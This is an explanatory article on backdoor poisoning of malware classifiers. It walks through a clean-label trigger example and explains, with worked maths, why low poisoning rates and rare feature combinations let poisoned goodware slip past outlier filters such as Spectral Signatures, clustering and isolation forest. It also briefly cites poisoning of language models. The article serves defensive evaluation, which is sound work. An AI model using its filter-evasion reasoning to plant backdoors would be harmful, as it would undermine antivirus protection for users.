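# How well poisoning defences detect family-selective and low-rate backdoors in malware classifiers

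## What is a malware backdoor, and what would a filter have to find?

A malware classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts files into malware and harmless software, called goodware. Antivirus companies train these models on large collections of labelled files and use them as a fast first check, often before a program has run. Because malware keeps changing, the companies retrain their models on new files, many of which come from outside sources. An attacker who slips altered files into that supply can plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that makes the model misclassify inputs containing a chosen pattern, called the trigger, but leaves its classification of other inputs unchanged. One defence is to find and discard the altered files before training. How hard they are to find depends on how the model represents them.

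### From a file to a row of numbers

Research on malware backdoors has concentrated on static classifiers, which examine a file without running it. Dynamic analysis, by contrast, runs the program in a sealed environment and records its behaviour. A static classifier needs each file converted into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and someone has to decide which facts about the file to include.

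For Windows programs, the common choice comes from *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which released features and labels for 1.1 million files. Its code collects eight groups of features. Five come from the file's structure: general properties such as size, the header, the sections, the functions the program imports from Windows libraries, and the functions it exports to other programs. The other three don't depend on structure. They record how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes are in different stretches of the file, and some statistics on readable text. Sizes and counts go into the vector almost directly. One program may import ten functions and another a thousand, so to keep the vector's length fixed, the code runs every function name through a formula that assigns it to one of 1,024 slots. Two names sometimes land in the same slot. The format's second version had 2,381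 numbers per file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third version, which has 2,568, along with 3.2 million newer files.

Android research mostly builds on the scheme in *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014). The tool extracts eight sets of text strings from an app, four from the manifest (the file that lists, among other things, the permissions the app requests) and four from the code. Each distinct string in the collection of apps becomes a yes/no feature. There are roughly 545,000 features, and any single app has only a handful of them. The classifier, a linear support vector machine, gives each feature a weight. An app's score is the sum of its features' weights, and the classifier labels the app as malware if the score is above a threshold.

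Researchers call these numbers the feature space and the real files behind them the problem space. The difference matters when reading results because an experimenter can overwrite any number in a vector, but an attacker needs a working program from which the extraction code will compute that number.

### Where an outsider can add files

Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on a year of files and found almost no loss in performance when they tested it on files from the following twelve weeks. It did worse on malware families that had not appeared in the training year. On those, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.899, against 0.997 for the full test set. Part of that gap arises because the smaller test had 2,709 malicious files to 303,000 harmless ones, and the measure drops as malware gets rarer. They still conclude that new families are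 where performance degrades, and the remedy is fresh training data.

Much of that data passes through public scanning services, the best known being VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file, which more than 70 antivirus scanners then examine. The scanners' makers receive the results and use them to improve their own systems, and premium customers may receive the file itself. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how such files end up in a commercial classifier's training data. A security company acquires them from a feed, with labels derived from the scanners' verdicts, adds a small vetted collection of its own, extracts features and trains the classifier. Companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, too many for analysts to inspect. They need outside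 sources most for goodware, which is hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular programs, and the same source code put through different compilers. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that an attacker gets in through this pipeline.

Somebody has already skewed such a feed with manipulated files. An AI Vulnerability Database entry credited to McAfee's researchers (AVID, 2023) describes a batch of files on VirusTotal that an unknown person had produced by running one original through a code-mutating tool. Some of the variants would not run, yet they still received the same ransomware family label. The files were malware and carried no trigger, so this was not a backdoor.

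### A backdoor in five features

Suppose a classifier works like Drebin but has only five yes/no features, A to E, and labels a file as malware when its score is above zero. After training on clean files, it gives A a weight of +2 and B a weight of +1 because malware often has them, and C a weight of −1 because goodware often has it. D and E are rare everywhere and have weights near zero. A malicious program with A and B scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the classifier correctly labels it as malware.

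An attacker now takes five harmless programs, adds D and E to each without changing what the programs do, and submits them to a public feed. The scanners find nothing malicious, which is correct, and the five files enter the next training set with the label "benign". That set holds 1,000 files, 500 of them goodware. Within it D and E occur together only in goodware, so the retrained model gives each of them a weight of −2. The attacker then adds D and E to the malicious program. Its score is 2 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −1, and it passes. Files without D and E score exactly as they did before. (A real model would seldom shift so far for five files; the weights are there for the arithmetic.)

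D and E together are the trigger. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned. Here it is 0.5% of the whole set or 1% of the benign class, so a rate is hard to interpret without its base. This is clean-label poisoning because the five files kept their correct labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker also falsifies labels, for instance by having malware labelled as goodware. Severi and colleagues argue that attackers on malware classifiers have practically no choice but to use clean-label poisoning, since the labels come from scanners they do not control.

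Because of that constraint, the poisoned samples are goodware. To teach a model that the trigger means "benign", the attacker needs files that carry both the trigger and the benign label, and scanners give that label to files in which they find nothing malicious. A defender who searches the training set for suspicious malware is therefore looking in the wrong class. A filter has to find a small number of slightly odd files among a great many harmless ones.

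Rechecking the labels does not help, because they are correct. Severi and colleagues planted triggers in a sample of 100 harmless Windows programs and ran them through an analysis sandbox and two commercial antivirus engines. Every successfully altered program kept its benign label. Waiting does not help either, because a harmless program with a trigger in it will still look harmless a month later. Waiting does help against ordinary labelling mistakes. Joyce and colleagues call a file benign only if no scanner flags it at least 30 days after it first appeared, and this rule caught 6,315 malicious files that every scanner had at first missed.

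Unusual files are also common among goodware. The poisoned files resemble one another in the trigger features, but so do successive versions of one program, or unrelated programs from one compiler. Severi and colleagues give this as a main reason why defence is hard, since the attacker's dense cluster sits among others that arise naturally. Poisoned files are also a small share of the training data. In their main Windows test of defences, 6,000 poisoned files made up 1% of the whole training set and about 2% of its benign class. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, a study of Android classifiers, Yang, Chen and colleagues used about 100 poisoned apps by default, 0.1% of the whole training set, among roughly 90,000 harmless ones.

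### What a backdoor is not

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters a malicious file until the classifier mislabels it. Cleaning the training data doesn't prevent this, because the attacker hasn't tampered with that data. A backdoor attack takes more effort at the start, because the attacker has to get files into the training set, but the same trigger can then be used in many malicious files.

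Poisoning can also do damage without a trigger. Availability poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general, and targeted poisoning makes it misclassify one particular file. A defender may notice a general loss of accuracy by testing the retrained model on trusted files, but that test is close to useless against a backdoor, because a model with a working backdoor can still classify clean files accurately. Utomo and colleagues compared eight ways of constructing a trigger, each with two ways of choosing which goodware to poison, on a Windows dataset at a poisoning rate of 1%. The attack success rate, the share of previously detected malware that passed once it carried the trigger, ranged from 6% to 99%, while accuracy on clean files stayed between 97.6% and 98.0%.

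### All malware, or one author's

In the five-feature example, any malicious program with an ordinary score passes as benign once it has D and E, whoever wrote it. A backdoor whose trigger works for any malware is called a universal backdoor, and the attack of Severi and colleagues is one. A family-selective backdoor has a trigger meant to work for one malware family, a group of programs with common ancestry or authorship, and not for others.

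Yang and colleagues observe that malware authors gain little by protecting anyone's work but their own. A backdoor that protects all malware also gives a defender who inspects the model more to notice, because it changes the model's behaviour across the whole malware class. A narrower backdoor should disturb the model less and need fewer poisoned files. This argument rests on plausible incentives, not a record of what malware authors have done. Many families are also tiny. Of the 6,787 that Joyce and colleagues identified, 3,124 have five files or fewer in their dataset, so a model could miss every file from one such family with almost no change in its overall results.

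Selectivity is possible because members of a family resemble each other. In ten Android families, Yang and colleagues found that feature vectors were closer on average within each family than between that family and the rest. An attacker can therefore look for a trigger that changes the verdict only when combined with features the family already has. A plain sum of weights, as in the example, is poorly suited to this because D and E subtract the same amount from every score. The neural network that Yang and colleagues attacked can respond to combinations of features. The poisoned training files are still goodware, and none has to come from the protected family, so nothing in the training set need show which family the attacker chose. In practice, such triggers vary in how selective they are.

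### Four places to look

A defender can look for the backdoor in individual training samples, whole classes of the training set, the trained model, or the inputs that arrive once the model is in use.

A method that filters training samples scores each file by how unusual it is and discards the files with the highest scores. An experimenter who planted the poisoned files can compare them with the discarded files to calculate poison recall, the share of poisoned files that the filter removed. Other kinds of method do not produce this number by themselves.

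Methods that judge a whole class test whether its members fall into two groups. Activation Clustering, for instance, groups the files of one class by the internal activations they produce in a trained neural network, on the theory that the network reaches the same label differently for clean and poisoned files. The result applies to the class as a whole ("this looks poisoned"). If the defender then deletes the smaller group, the method becomes a sample filter, and its poison recall can be measured like that of any other filter.

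Inspecting the trained model can reveal a backdoor even when none of the training files look suspicious. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change that pushes inputs into one class, since a backdoor should make that unusually easy. MNTD trains many models, some clean and some with backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their responses to test queries. Both methods test whether a model has a backdoor, but they don't identify the files that caused it. Yang and colleagues point out that they also tend to assume a trigger works for an entire class, which isn't true of a family-selective backdoor.

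Once the company has shipped the poisoned model, a run-time defence has to catch malware that carries the trigger. STRIP mixes each incoming input with others and measures how much the model's prediction varies. A prediction that hardly varies suggests that a trigger is determining it. The detection rate is the share of trigger-carrying malware caught, and it doesn't measure how many poisoned files were in the training set.

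Research on defences is spread very unevenly across these stages. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them tested on images. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, another third work during training, and less than 5% either act before training or combine several stages. The great majority were tested only against dirty-label attacks. Deciding which of last month's files to leave out of the next training run, as a company would need to do, is therefore the least studied version of the problem.

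## What does a reported detection rate measure?

Researchers report a poisoning filter's performance in at least half a dozen ways, and the same filter can look excellent by one measure and hopeless by another. For example, an attacker might poison 100 of the 90,000 benign-class files that a company is considering for its next training run, about the proportions in Yang and colleagues' Android experiments. A filter then scores every file for how unusual it is and discards the top 2%, which is 1,800 files.

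### One filter, several numbers

Suppose 90 of the 100 poisoned files are among the 1,800 discarded. Poison recall is then 90%. Precision, the share of discarded files that are poisoned, is 90 out of 1,800, or 5%. The filter has also discarded 1,710 of the 89,900 clean files, a clean loss of 1.9%. Most papers call clean loss the false positive rate, but *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) uses that name for the share of discarded files that are clean, which here is 95%.

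The filter's precision was close to the maximum its removal budget allowed. The budget is 18 times the number of poisoned files, so precision would be only 5.6% even if the filter caught all 100. A budget that is too small limits recall. If 2% of a class is poisoned and the filter discards 1% of the class, recall cannot exceed 50%.

The precision is low because poisoned files are rare, an effect people often overlook. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If there are 100 harmless items for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. The company's benign class has 899 clean files for every poisoned one. Whether the low precision matters depends on what happens to the discarded files. Analysts who had to inspect them would find one poisoned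 file in twenty, but a company that just leaves them out may not miss 1.9% of its goodware.

Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) uses F1 to evaluate detection of poisoned samples, and *TED-LaST* (2025) reports precision and F1 at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean inputs. The company's filter has an F1 of 0.09. With the same recall and clean loss, it would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test set that was half poisoned. An F1 score measured at one proportion of poisoned files therefore can't be assumed to hold at another.

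*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) includes the clean loss at full recall, the point where the detector has caught every poisoned sample. This suits a defender who must remove every poisoned file, but one well-hidden file can greatly increase the figure. If 99 poisoned files score above every clean file and the last one ranks in the middle, the clean loss is 50%.

### Lift and surviving poisons

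Two measures make studies easier to compare. The first, lift over random removal, is poison recall (the share of poisoned files removed) divided by clean loss (the share of clean files removed). A filter that discarded 2% of the files at random would remove about 2% of each, a lift of about 1. The second is the number of poisoned files that remain after filtering, since the model trains on these.

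| Filter discarding 1,800 of 90,000 files | Poison recall | Precision | Clean loss | Lift | Surviving poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1 | 98 |
| The company's filter | 90% | 5% | 1.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Perfect ranking | 100% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 53 | 0 |

Recall alone can make a filter that barely works look effective. In one of their tests on a neural network, Severi and colleagues filtered the training set with HDBSCAN, a clustering method, and removed 3,075 of 6,000 poisoned files, a recall of 51%. The filter also removed 137,597 clean files, about 46% of the goodware, so its lift was roughly 1.1. The poisoned share of the benign class stayed close to 2%, and after retraining the attack success rate (ASR) was 65%, up from 59%.

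A filter with low recall can also do worse than random removal. Utomo and colleagues use poison recall as their main measure of detectability and report the counts of clean files removed only in supplementary data, so lift has to be estimated from the filter's settings. Against one trigger, an outlier detector set to flag 2% of files removed 1.1% of the poisoned ones. That is a lift of about one half, compared with an expected lift of one for removing files at random.

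Lift has a ceiling because recall can't exceed 100%. A filter that removes 15% of the clean files cannot have a lift above 6.7, however well it ranks files, so two lifts are fully comparable only when the filters remove similar shares of the clean files. Lift also doesn't measure how many poisoned files remain. A recall of 90% leaves ten out of 100 poisoned files and 600 out of 6,000, but the lift is the same in both cases if the clean loss is the same.

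The company then needs to know whether ten poisoned files are enough to plant a backdoor. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that they are in some attacks on an Android classifier. The number of poisoned files that the defence misses is a better guide here than the percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a language model barely changes as the training set grows. This evidence is only suggestive, because malware classifiers are very different models. If they behave similarly, though, ten missed files would be about as dangerous in a set of nine million as in one of 90,000.

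### An AUC needs a unit

The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned file above a random clean one. It summarises the ranking over every possible threshold, while the company uses only one. Suppose two detectors both have an AUC of 0.95. The first ranks every poisoned file above 95% of the clean files and below the remaining 5%, so discarding the top 2% removes no poisoned files. The second ranks 90 of the 100 poisoned files at the top and scatters the other ten at random, so discarding the top 2% removes about 90 of them. *Dos and Don'ts* recommends computing the AUC only over the range of false positive rates that a defender could tolerate, which would distinguish these two detectors.

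*STRIP* (2019), a run-time defence that mixes each incoming input with others, is evaluated with two error rates. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that it lets through. Yang and colleagues ran STRIP against an ordinary universal backdoor and measured an average AUC of 0.80, but at a false rejection rate of 3%, the false acceptance rate was 97%. STRIP therefore flagged 3% of both triggered and clean inputs, which is no better than chance. At a false rejection rate of 15%, it missed about a third of the triggered inputs. These rates are measured on inputs to a finished model, not on training files.

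MNTD tries to tell backdoored models from clean ones, so its AUC measures how well it ranks whole models. Yang and colleagues gave it 256 clean models and 256 with a backdoor. For three family-selective backdoors, its AUC was between 0.518 and 0.545 in its stronger configuration, so it could barely tell the two kinds of model apart. Those AUCs would have been the same whether a filter applied to the training files behind one of the models found all of the poisoned files or none. MNTD reached 0.960 against the universal backdoor, but the company could not have used even that score to decide which files to delete.

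Tian and colleagues also tested MNTD, but they report its accuracy, which was 83.65% on backdoored Windows classifiers and 52.58% on Android ones. Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how many of the tested models were clean, so these figures can't be compared with an AUC.

### Did the backdoor survive?

Defenders most want to know the ASR after filtering and retraining. It also takes the most computation to measure, because every change to the filter means training the model again. Measuring it for 252 combinations of attack and filter settings took Le and colleagues 1,260 hours on high-end graphics processors. Many studies report only poison recall because it needs just one training run.

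The study tested whether recall is a fair substitute for measuring a defence's real success. Its models write short descriptions of source code, and its filter was Spectral Signatures, which scores samples by how far they lie along the main directions of variation in the model's internal representation. Across all settings, the rank correlation between recall and the defence's real success was 0.31, where 1 would mean that both ranked the settings identically. The correlation was strong when 1% of the training set was poisoned (0.86) and about zero at 5% and 10%. The clean share of the files left after filtering tracked real success much more closely, with an overall correlation of 0.76, probably partly because it reflects how many poisoned samples there were at the start. A large removal budget also doesn't inflate this measure, since discarding more files at random raises recall but leaves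 the clean share unchanged.

Even a count of survivors doesn't settle the matter when the triggers differ. In a follow-up on a newer code model, with 1% of the data poisoned, every filtered training set was more than 99.9% clean, yet the ASR ranged from 12.5% to 100%. One set that was 99.957% clean still gave the attacker a perfect score, while another at 99.956% gave 25%. (All the rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they may rest on very few test cases.)

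Papers measure attack success rate (ASR) differently. Yang et al., Severi et al. and Utomo et al. count only malware that the clean model detects. Abad et al., in their review of backdoor defences, define ASR over all triggered inputs, so malware that the clean model would have missed anyway can count as a success for the backdoor. Severi et al. and Tian et al. report accuracy on triggered malware, where a low number means a strong attack.

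Some triggers also work without any poisoning, because they make malware look more like goodware. Tian and colleagues put one such trigger into malware, and a neural network trained only on clean files classified 81% of it as goodware. Even a filter that removed every poisoned file from the training data would not lower that rate. Such a filter would look like a failure in a study that reported only the attack success rate after filtering, so a study also needs to report the clean model's result on the same trigger.

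A low ASR can also mean that a defence has removed nearly everything the model learned, along with the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested a defence called AIBD on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. At poisoning rates up to 1%, it kept the average ASR at 0.1% or less, but the defended models classified only about 3% of clean images correctly.

### One per cent of what?

Severi and colleagues report their 1% poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set of 600,000 files, which amounts to 6,000 poisoned files. Tian and colleagues use the same Windows dataset but report rates as a share of its benign half. The smallest attack in their main comparison used 30 files, or 0.01%. That is 1/200 as many files as Severi and colleagues used, although the reported rates differ only by a factor of 100.

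The size of the error depends on how much of the dataset is goodware. In the Android data of Yang and colleagues, about nine apps in ten are goodware, so the choice of base hardly matters: 0.1% of the whole training set is 0.11% of the benign class. In a balanced set, a rate doubles when it is calculated on the benign class instead of the whole set. Half of the 120,000 files in the main dataset of Utomo and colleagues are goodware, so a rate of 1% means 1,200 files if the base is the whole dataset and 600 if it is the benign class.

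When a removal budget is given as a percentage, readers also need to know what it is a percentage of. One of the filters that Severi and colleagues tried discarded 45,000 files, which is 15% of the goodware but 7.5% of all the files. Giving the number of files avoids this confusion, and most papers include enough detail to calculate it.

### What defence papers report

Abad and colleagues checked which of these numbers their 183 papers report. About 65% of the defence papers from AI conferences report ASR, as do about 80% of those from security conferences. Only 48% and 39%, respectively, report accuracy on clean data, so many readers cannot tell whether a defence works by damaging the model's normal performance. Around 58% consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows or guesses which defence is in place. Only nine of the 183 measure how stealthy the tested attacks were. The reviewers also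 found papers that used different names for the same metric or introduced new metrics without a clear reason.

Test conditions vary as much as the metrics. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images that the reviewers regard as toy problems. There is no common standard for poisoning rates, and researchers most often choose 1% or 5%. About 5% of the papers use a rate of 0.5%, which is five times the 0.1% default in the Android experiments of Yang and colleagues.

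These choices change the results. When Abad and colleagues ran Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-100, the average ASR after the defence was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 95% at 20%. A paper that reported only the first figure could give a much better impression of the method than one that reported only the second. Abad and colleagues tested only image data, and they say their use of each defence's default settings probably understates what some of the defences could do.

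They also repeated one experiment ten times with each defence. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half, so an ASR from a single run is weak evidence. The ASR can vary just as much for malware classifiers. One trigger that Utomo and colleagues tested had an average ASR of 79% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

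## How do outlier filters work, and why do small poisoning rates weaken some of them?

The company's filter ranked files by how unusual they were, which can be measured in several ways. Spectral Signatures measures how far a file lies from the average of its class. Clustering methods look for groups of files that sit apart from the rest. Isolation forest measures how easily a file can be separated from the others. Spectral Signatures and clustering both rely on there being many poisoned files, so they weaken as the attacker uses fewer. Isolation forest mostly avoids this problem but has other weaknesses.

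### Spectral Signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes an outlier filter designed for neural networks that classify images. The defender first trains a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples, and records each sample's representation, the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces for it. Within each class, the defender then uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the representations vary most around their average. A sample's outlier score is its squared distance from that average along this direction. The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

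The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned samples in each class, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that many samples from the class. A company that expected at most 100 poisoned files in the benign class would delete 150 files from it, even if none were poisoned.

The filter scores samples along a single direction, so it works only if the poisoned samples cause most of the variation in that direction. Suppose they make up a share e of the class, and their average differs from the clean average by a shift d of length |d|. The average of the whole class then lies e|d| from the clean average and (1 − e)|d| from the poisoned one. Squaring these distances and weighting them by each group's share of the class gives the variance that the poisoning adds along d, which is (1 − e)e²|d|² + e(1 − e)²|d|² = e(1 − e)|d|². When e is small, this is close to e|d|², so a tenth as many poisoned samples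 add about a tenth as much variance.

If the clean files' largest variance in any direction is 25 (a standard deviation of 5), the poisoned files determine the direction of greatest variation once e(1 − e)|d|² exceeds 25. The shift can be somewhat smaller if the clean files also vary along d, because the two variances add. With 1% of the class poisoned, the shift has to be about 50, or ten standard deviations. For the company, with 100 poisoned files in 90,000, it has to be about 150. If the shift is too small, the direction of greatest variation is a natural one, perhaps from small programs to large ones. The filter then deletes files from the ends of that range and catches poisoned files only if they happen to be there.

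Tran and colleagues prove a stricter condition, because the filter has to separate the two groups as well as find the right direction. They call the groups ε-spectrally separable (ε is their symbol for e) if some cut-off along the direction of greatest variance has less than a share e of the clean samples beyond it and less than a share e of the poisoned samples short of it. This is guaranteed if |d|² is at least 6σ²/e, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they describe their choice of constants as "somewhat arbitrary". With σ² = 25, the two thresholds are:

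| Poisoned share of the class | Shift needed to dominate | Shift that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 39 |
| 1% | 50 | 122 |
| 0.1% | 158 | 387 |
| 0.01% | 500 | 1,225 |

Both thresholds grow tenfold when the poisoned share falls a hundredfold. The actual shift need not grow with them, because using fewer poisoned files doesn't move each one further from the clean files. Using fewer may also do little to weaken the attack. In the code models that Le and colleagues attacked, every version of the attack could still reach an ASR of 100% with 1% of the data poisoned.

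For finite datasets, the proof also requires the number of poisoned samples (e times the number of samples in the class) to grow at least in proportion to the number of dimensions in the representation. The guarantee therefore does not cover a few dozen poisoned files in a representation with hundreds of dimensions, however large the training set.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter where these conditions are easiest to meet. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, which they call rates of 5% and 10%. Those rates are roughly 45 to 90 times the share of the benign class that Yang and colleagues poisoned by default. In most runs the filter removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and in the worst run 57 of 250 remained. The filter also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class to increase its natural variance.

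The images also had false labels. When a picture of a plane has the label "bird", the trigger is the best clue to that label, so the network learns to represent it strongly. Tran and colleagues found that this amplification was necessary, because the filter failed when they applied it directly to the pixels. In clean-label poisoning, the network can usually reach the correct label, "benign", from a file's ordinary features, so amplifying the trigger helps it less. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of image classifiers and related vision models, accordingly recommends spectral and activation filters for many attacks that use false labels and visible patches.

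Many malware classifiers are not neural networks, so they have no learned representation to examine. Severi and colleagues therefore applied Spectral Signatures to the feature values, keeping only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier. They let the filter remove up to 15% of the goodware, about five times what the original rule would allow for 6,000 poisoned files.

### Activation Clustering

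Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a network on the untrusted data. They record each sample's activations in the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers and group the samples by class. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters, making the total squared distance from samples to their cluster's centre as small as it can. It produces two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender needs another test to tell whether the split reflects poisoning.

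In one test, the defender treats a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share of the class that an attacker could plausibly have supplied. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while poisoned classes split into one cluster with nearly all the clean samples and another with nearly all the poisoned ones.

Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. A sample's score is its average distance to the other cluster minus its average distance to its own, divided by the larger of the two. The average over all samples is near 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15. Their clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15,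 but one class scored 0.09 both with and without poison. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the score depends heavily on the dataset and the network, and that the test missed more than half of the attacks.

Natural diversity can trigger both tests. Yang and colleagues found that an unpoisoned class of Android malware split into two clusters containing 4% and 96% of the samples, with a silhouette score of about 0.35.

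Chen and colleagues had the best results with a test that takes more computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the samples in that cluster. If the new network classifies a stop sign labelled "speed limit" as a stop sign, the mismatch exposes the attack. The test fails against clean-label poisoning because the poisoned samples have correct labels.

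A low poisoning rate causes trouble before any of these tests, when k-means divides the class. Separating the poisoned samples from the clean ones reduces the average squared distance by e(1 − e)|d|², the same quantity as before. Cutting a bell-shaped class with a variance of 25 down the middle reduces it by about 16. K-means therefore prefers to isolate the poisoned samples only if the shift is greater than about 40 at a rate of 1%, or 126 at 0.1%. With a smaller shift, it divides the clean samples in two and leaves the poisoned ones mixed in with them. (Compressing the activations first changes these figures, but the result still depends on e in the same way.)

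In the published tests of Activation Clustering, Chen and colleagues used much higher rates, poisoning between 10% and 33% of a class. On road signs, they could not plant a working backdoor at 10% or below. On handwritten digits, detection was almost perfect at every rate they tried. When they clustered the raw pixels instead of the activations, accuracy was 91% with a third of each class poisoned, but with a tenth poisoned it was 59%, little better than guessing.

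### HDBSCAN and the minimum cluster size

Severi and colleagues borrowed the idea of clustering but replaced k-means with HDBSCAN, which works out the number of clusters from the data and can leave some points out of every cluster. McInnes and Healy (2017) describe the algorithm in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*. It first measures each point's core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is small where points are crowded. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances, which pushes isolated points further from everything else. Next it arranges the points in a tree, in which one big cluster breaks into smaller ones as the distance allowed between neighbours shrinks. Finally, it keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities.

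The user also sets a minimum cluster size. When a branch with fewer points than this breaks off, its points drop out of the larger cluster instead of forming a new one.

Severi and colleagues expected files with the same trigger to form a tight cluster. They set the minimum cluster size at 3,000 files, 1% of the goodware, well below their 6,000 poisoned files. If an attacker poisoned only 600 files, those files could not form their own cluster even if their feature vectors were identical. They would either be left unclustered or join a larger cluster of mostly clean files. After clustering, Severi and colleagues discarded files from each cluster with a probability that depended on the cluster's silhouette score. The score of a larger cluster containing the 600 poisoned files would mostly reflect its clean files.

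The choice of k also limits what the filter can detect. Severi and colleagues give k both as 600 files and as 0.5% of the goodware, which would be 1,500. With k at 600, a poisoned file's core distance is the distance to its 600th nearest neighbour. If there are only 100 poisoned files, most of those neighbours are clean, and the poisoned group doesn't register as dense.

A defender can lower both settings, but then the small groups that occur naturally in goodware also become clusters, and the defender has to work out which of the many small clusters an attacker planted. Deleting every unclustered file would catch groups too small to form a cluster, but it would also delete every harmless file that resembles nothing else.

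### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, introduced by Liu, Ting and Zhou in 2008, separates samples with random cuts instead of measuring distance or density. *Detecting Anomalies Using Rotated Isolation Forest* (Monemizadeh and Kiani, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The algorithm draws 256 random samples, picks a random feature, and divides the samples at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum among them. It divides each part again in the same way, stopping when a part holds a single sample or has been produced by eight successive cuts. These divisions form a tree, and a forest usually has 100 trees.

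The algorithm then runs every file in the training set through every tree, including files that were not among the 256. It counts the cuts on each file's path, adds an allowance if eight cuts have not isolated the file, and averages the results over the trees. The file's score is 2 to the power of −h/c, where h is this average and c is the expected path length for the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 files. A file with an average path of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with an average path of 4 scores 0.76. The defender deletes the files with the highest scores.

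Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived a formula for the expected number of cuts when there is only one feature. Applying it to three tiny datasets gives these results:

| Values in the dataset | Unusual value | Expected cuts | Expected cuts for an ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 20 | 1.2 | 3.4 (for 3) |
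| 1, 2, 3, 4, 20, 21, 22 | 21 | 3.1 | 3.5 (for 3) |
| 1, 2, 3, 12, 21, 22, 23 | 12 | 2.4 | 3.5 (for 2) |

A lone 20 is easy to isolate because most random cuts fall in the wide gap below it. With two similar values beside it, the algorithm needs more cuts to separate the three from each other, and 21 looks almost ordinary. Because of this effect, called masking, a few poisoned files can be easier to find than many, the reverse of what happens with Spectral Signatures and clustering.

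Drawing only 256 files for each tree reduces masking further. When 2% of the goodware is poisoned, as in the main test by Severi and colleagues, a tree built from goodware contains about five poisoned files. At the company's rate of 100 poisoned files in 90,000, about three-quarters of the trees contain no poisoned files.

This helps only up to a point, because a tree can't split on a feature that has the same value in all 256 files. If the trigger is a yes/no feature that clean files never have, only trees whose sample includes a poisoned file can use it. At extremely low poisoning rates, those trees may be too few to affect the average much. This problem doesn't arise with a numerical feature that already varies among the clean files.

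### Rare values and extreme values

A value is extreme if it lies far from the average, and rare if few files have it. In the third dataset, 12 is rare but not extreme, because it is exactly the average. Spectral Signatures, applied to this one feature, would therefore give it the lowest possible score, zero. Isolation forest still separates it in fewer cuts than any other value in the dataset, but needs at least two cuts, one on each side, while a lone value at the edge may need only one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forest is less sensitive to such central anomalies than a detector based on distances to nearest neighbours.

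Each value in a trigger can be common in goodware while the combination is rare. Isolation forest is poorly suited to finding such combinations because each cut uses a single feature. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, 2019) gives the example of a table of all the world's animals. White animals and elephants are both common compared with white elephants, of which there are about fifty. Selecting by both colour and species quickly isolates the white elephants, but an algorithm that chooses attributes at random may cut on weight and age instead.

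Isolation forest can also miss outliers because it cuts the data one feature at a time. Monemizadeh and Kiani show that it gives low anomaly scores to some nearly empty regions because they line up with a normal cluster along one feature. One of Severi and colleagues' attacks used values that are common in goodware and escaped their isolation forest almost completely.

### Too many features, and too much odd goodware

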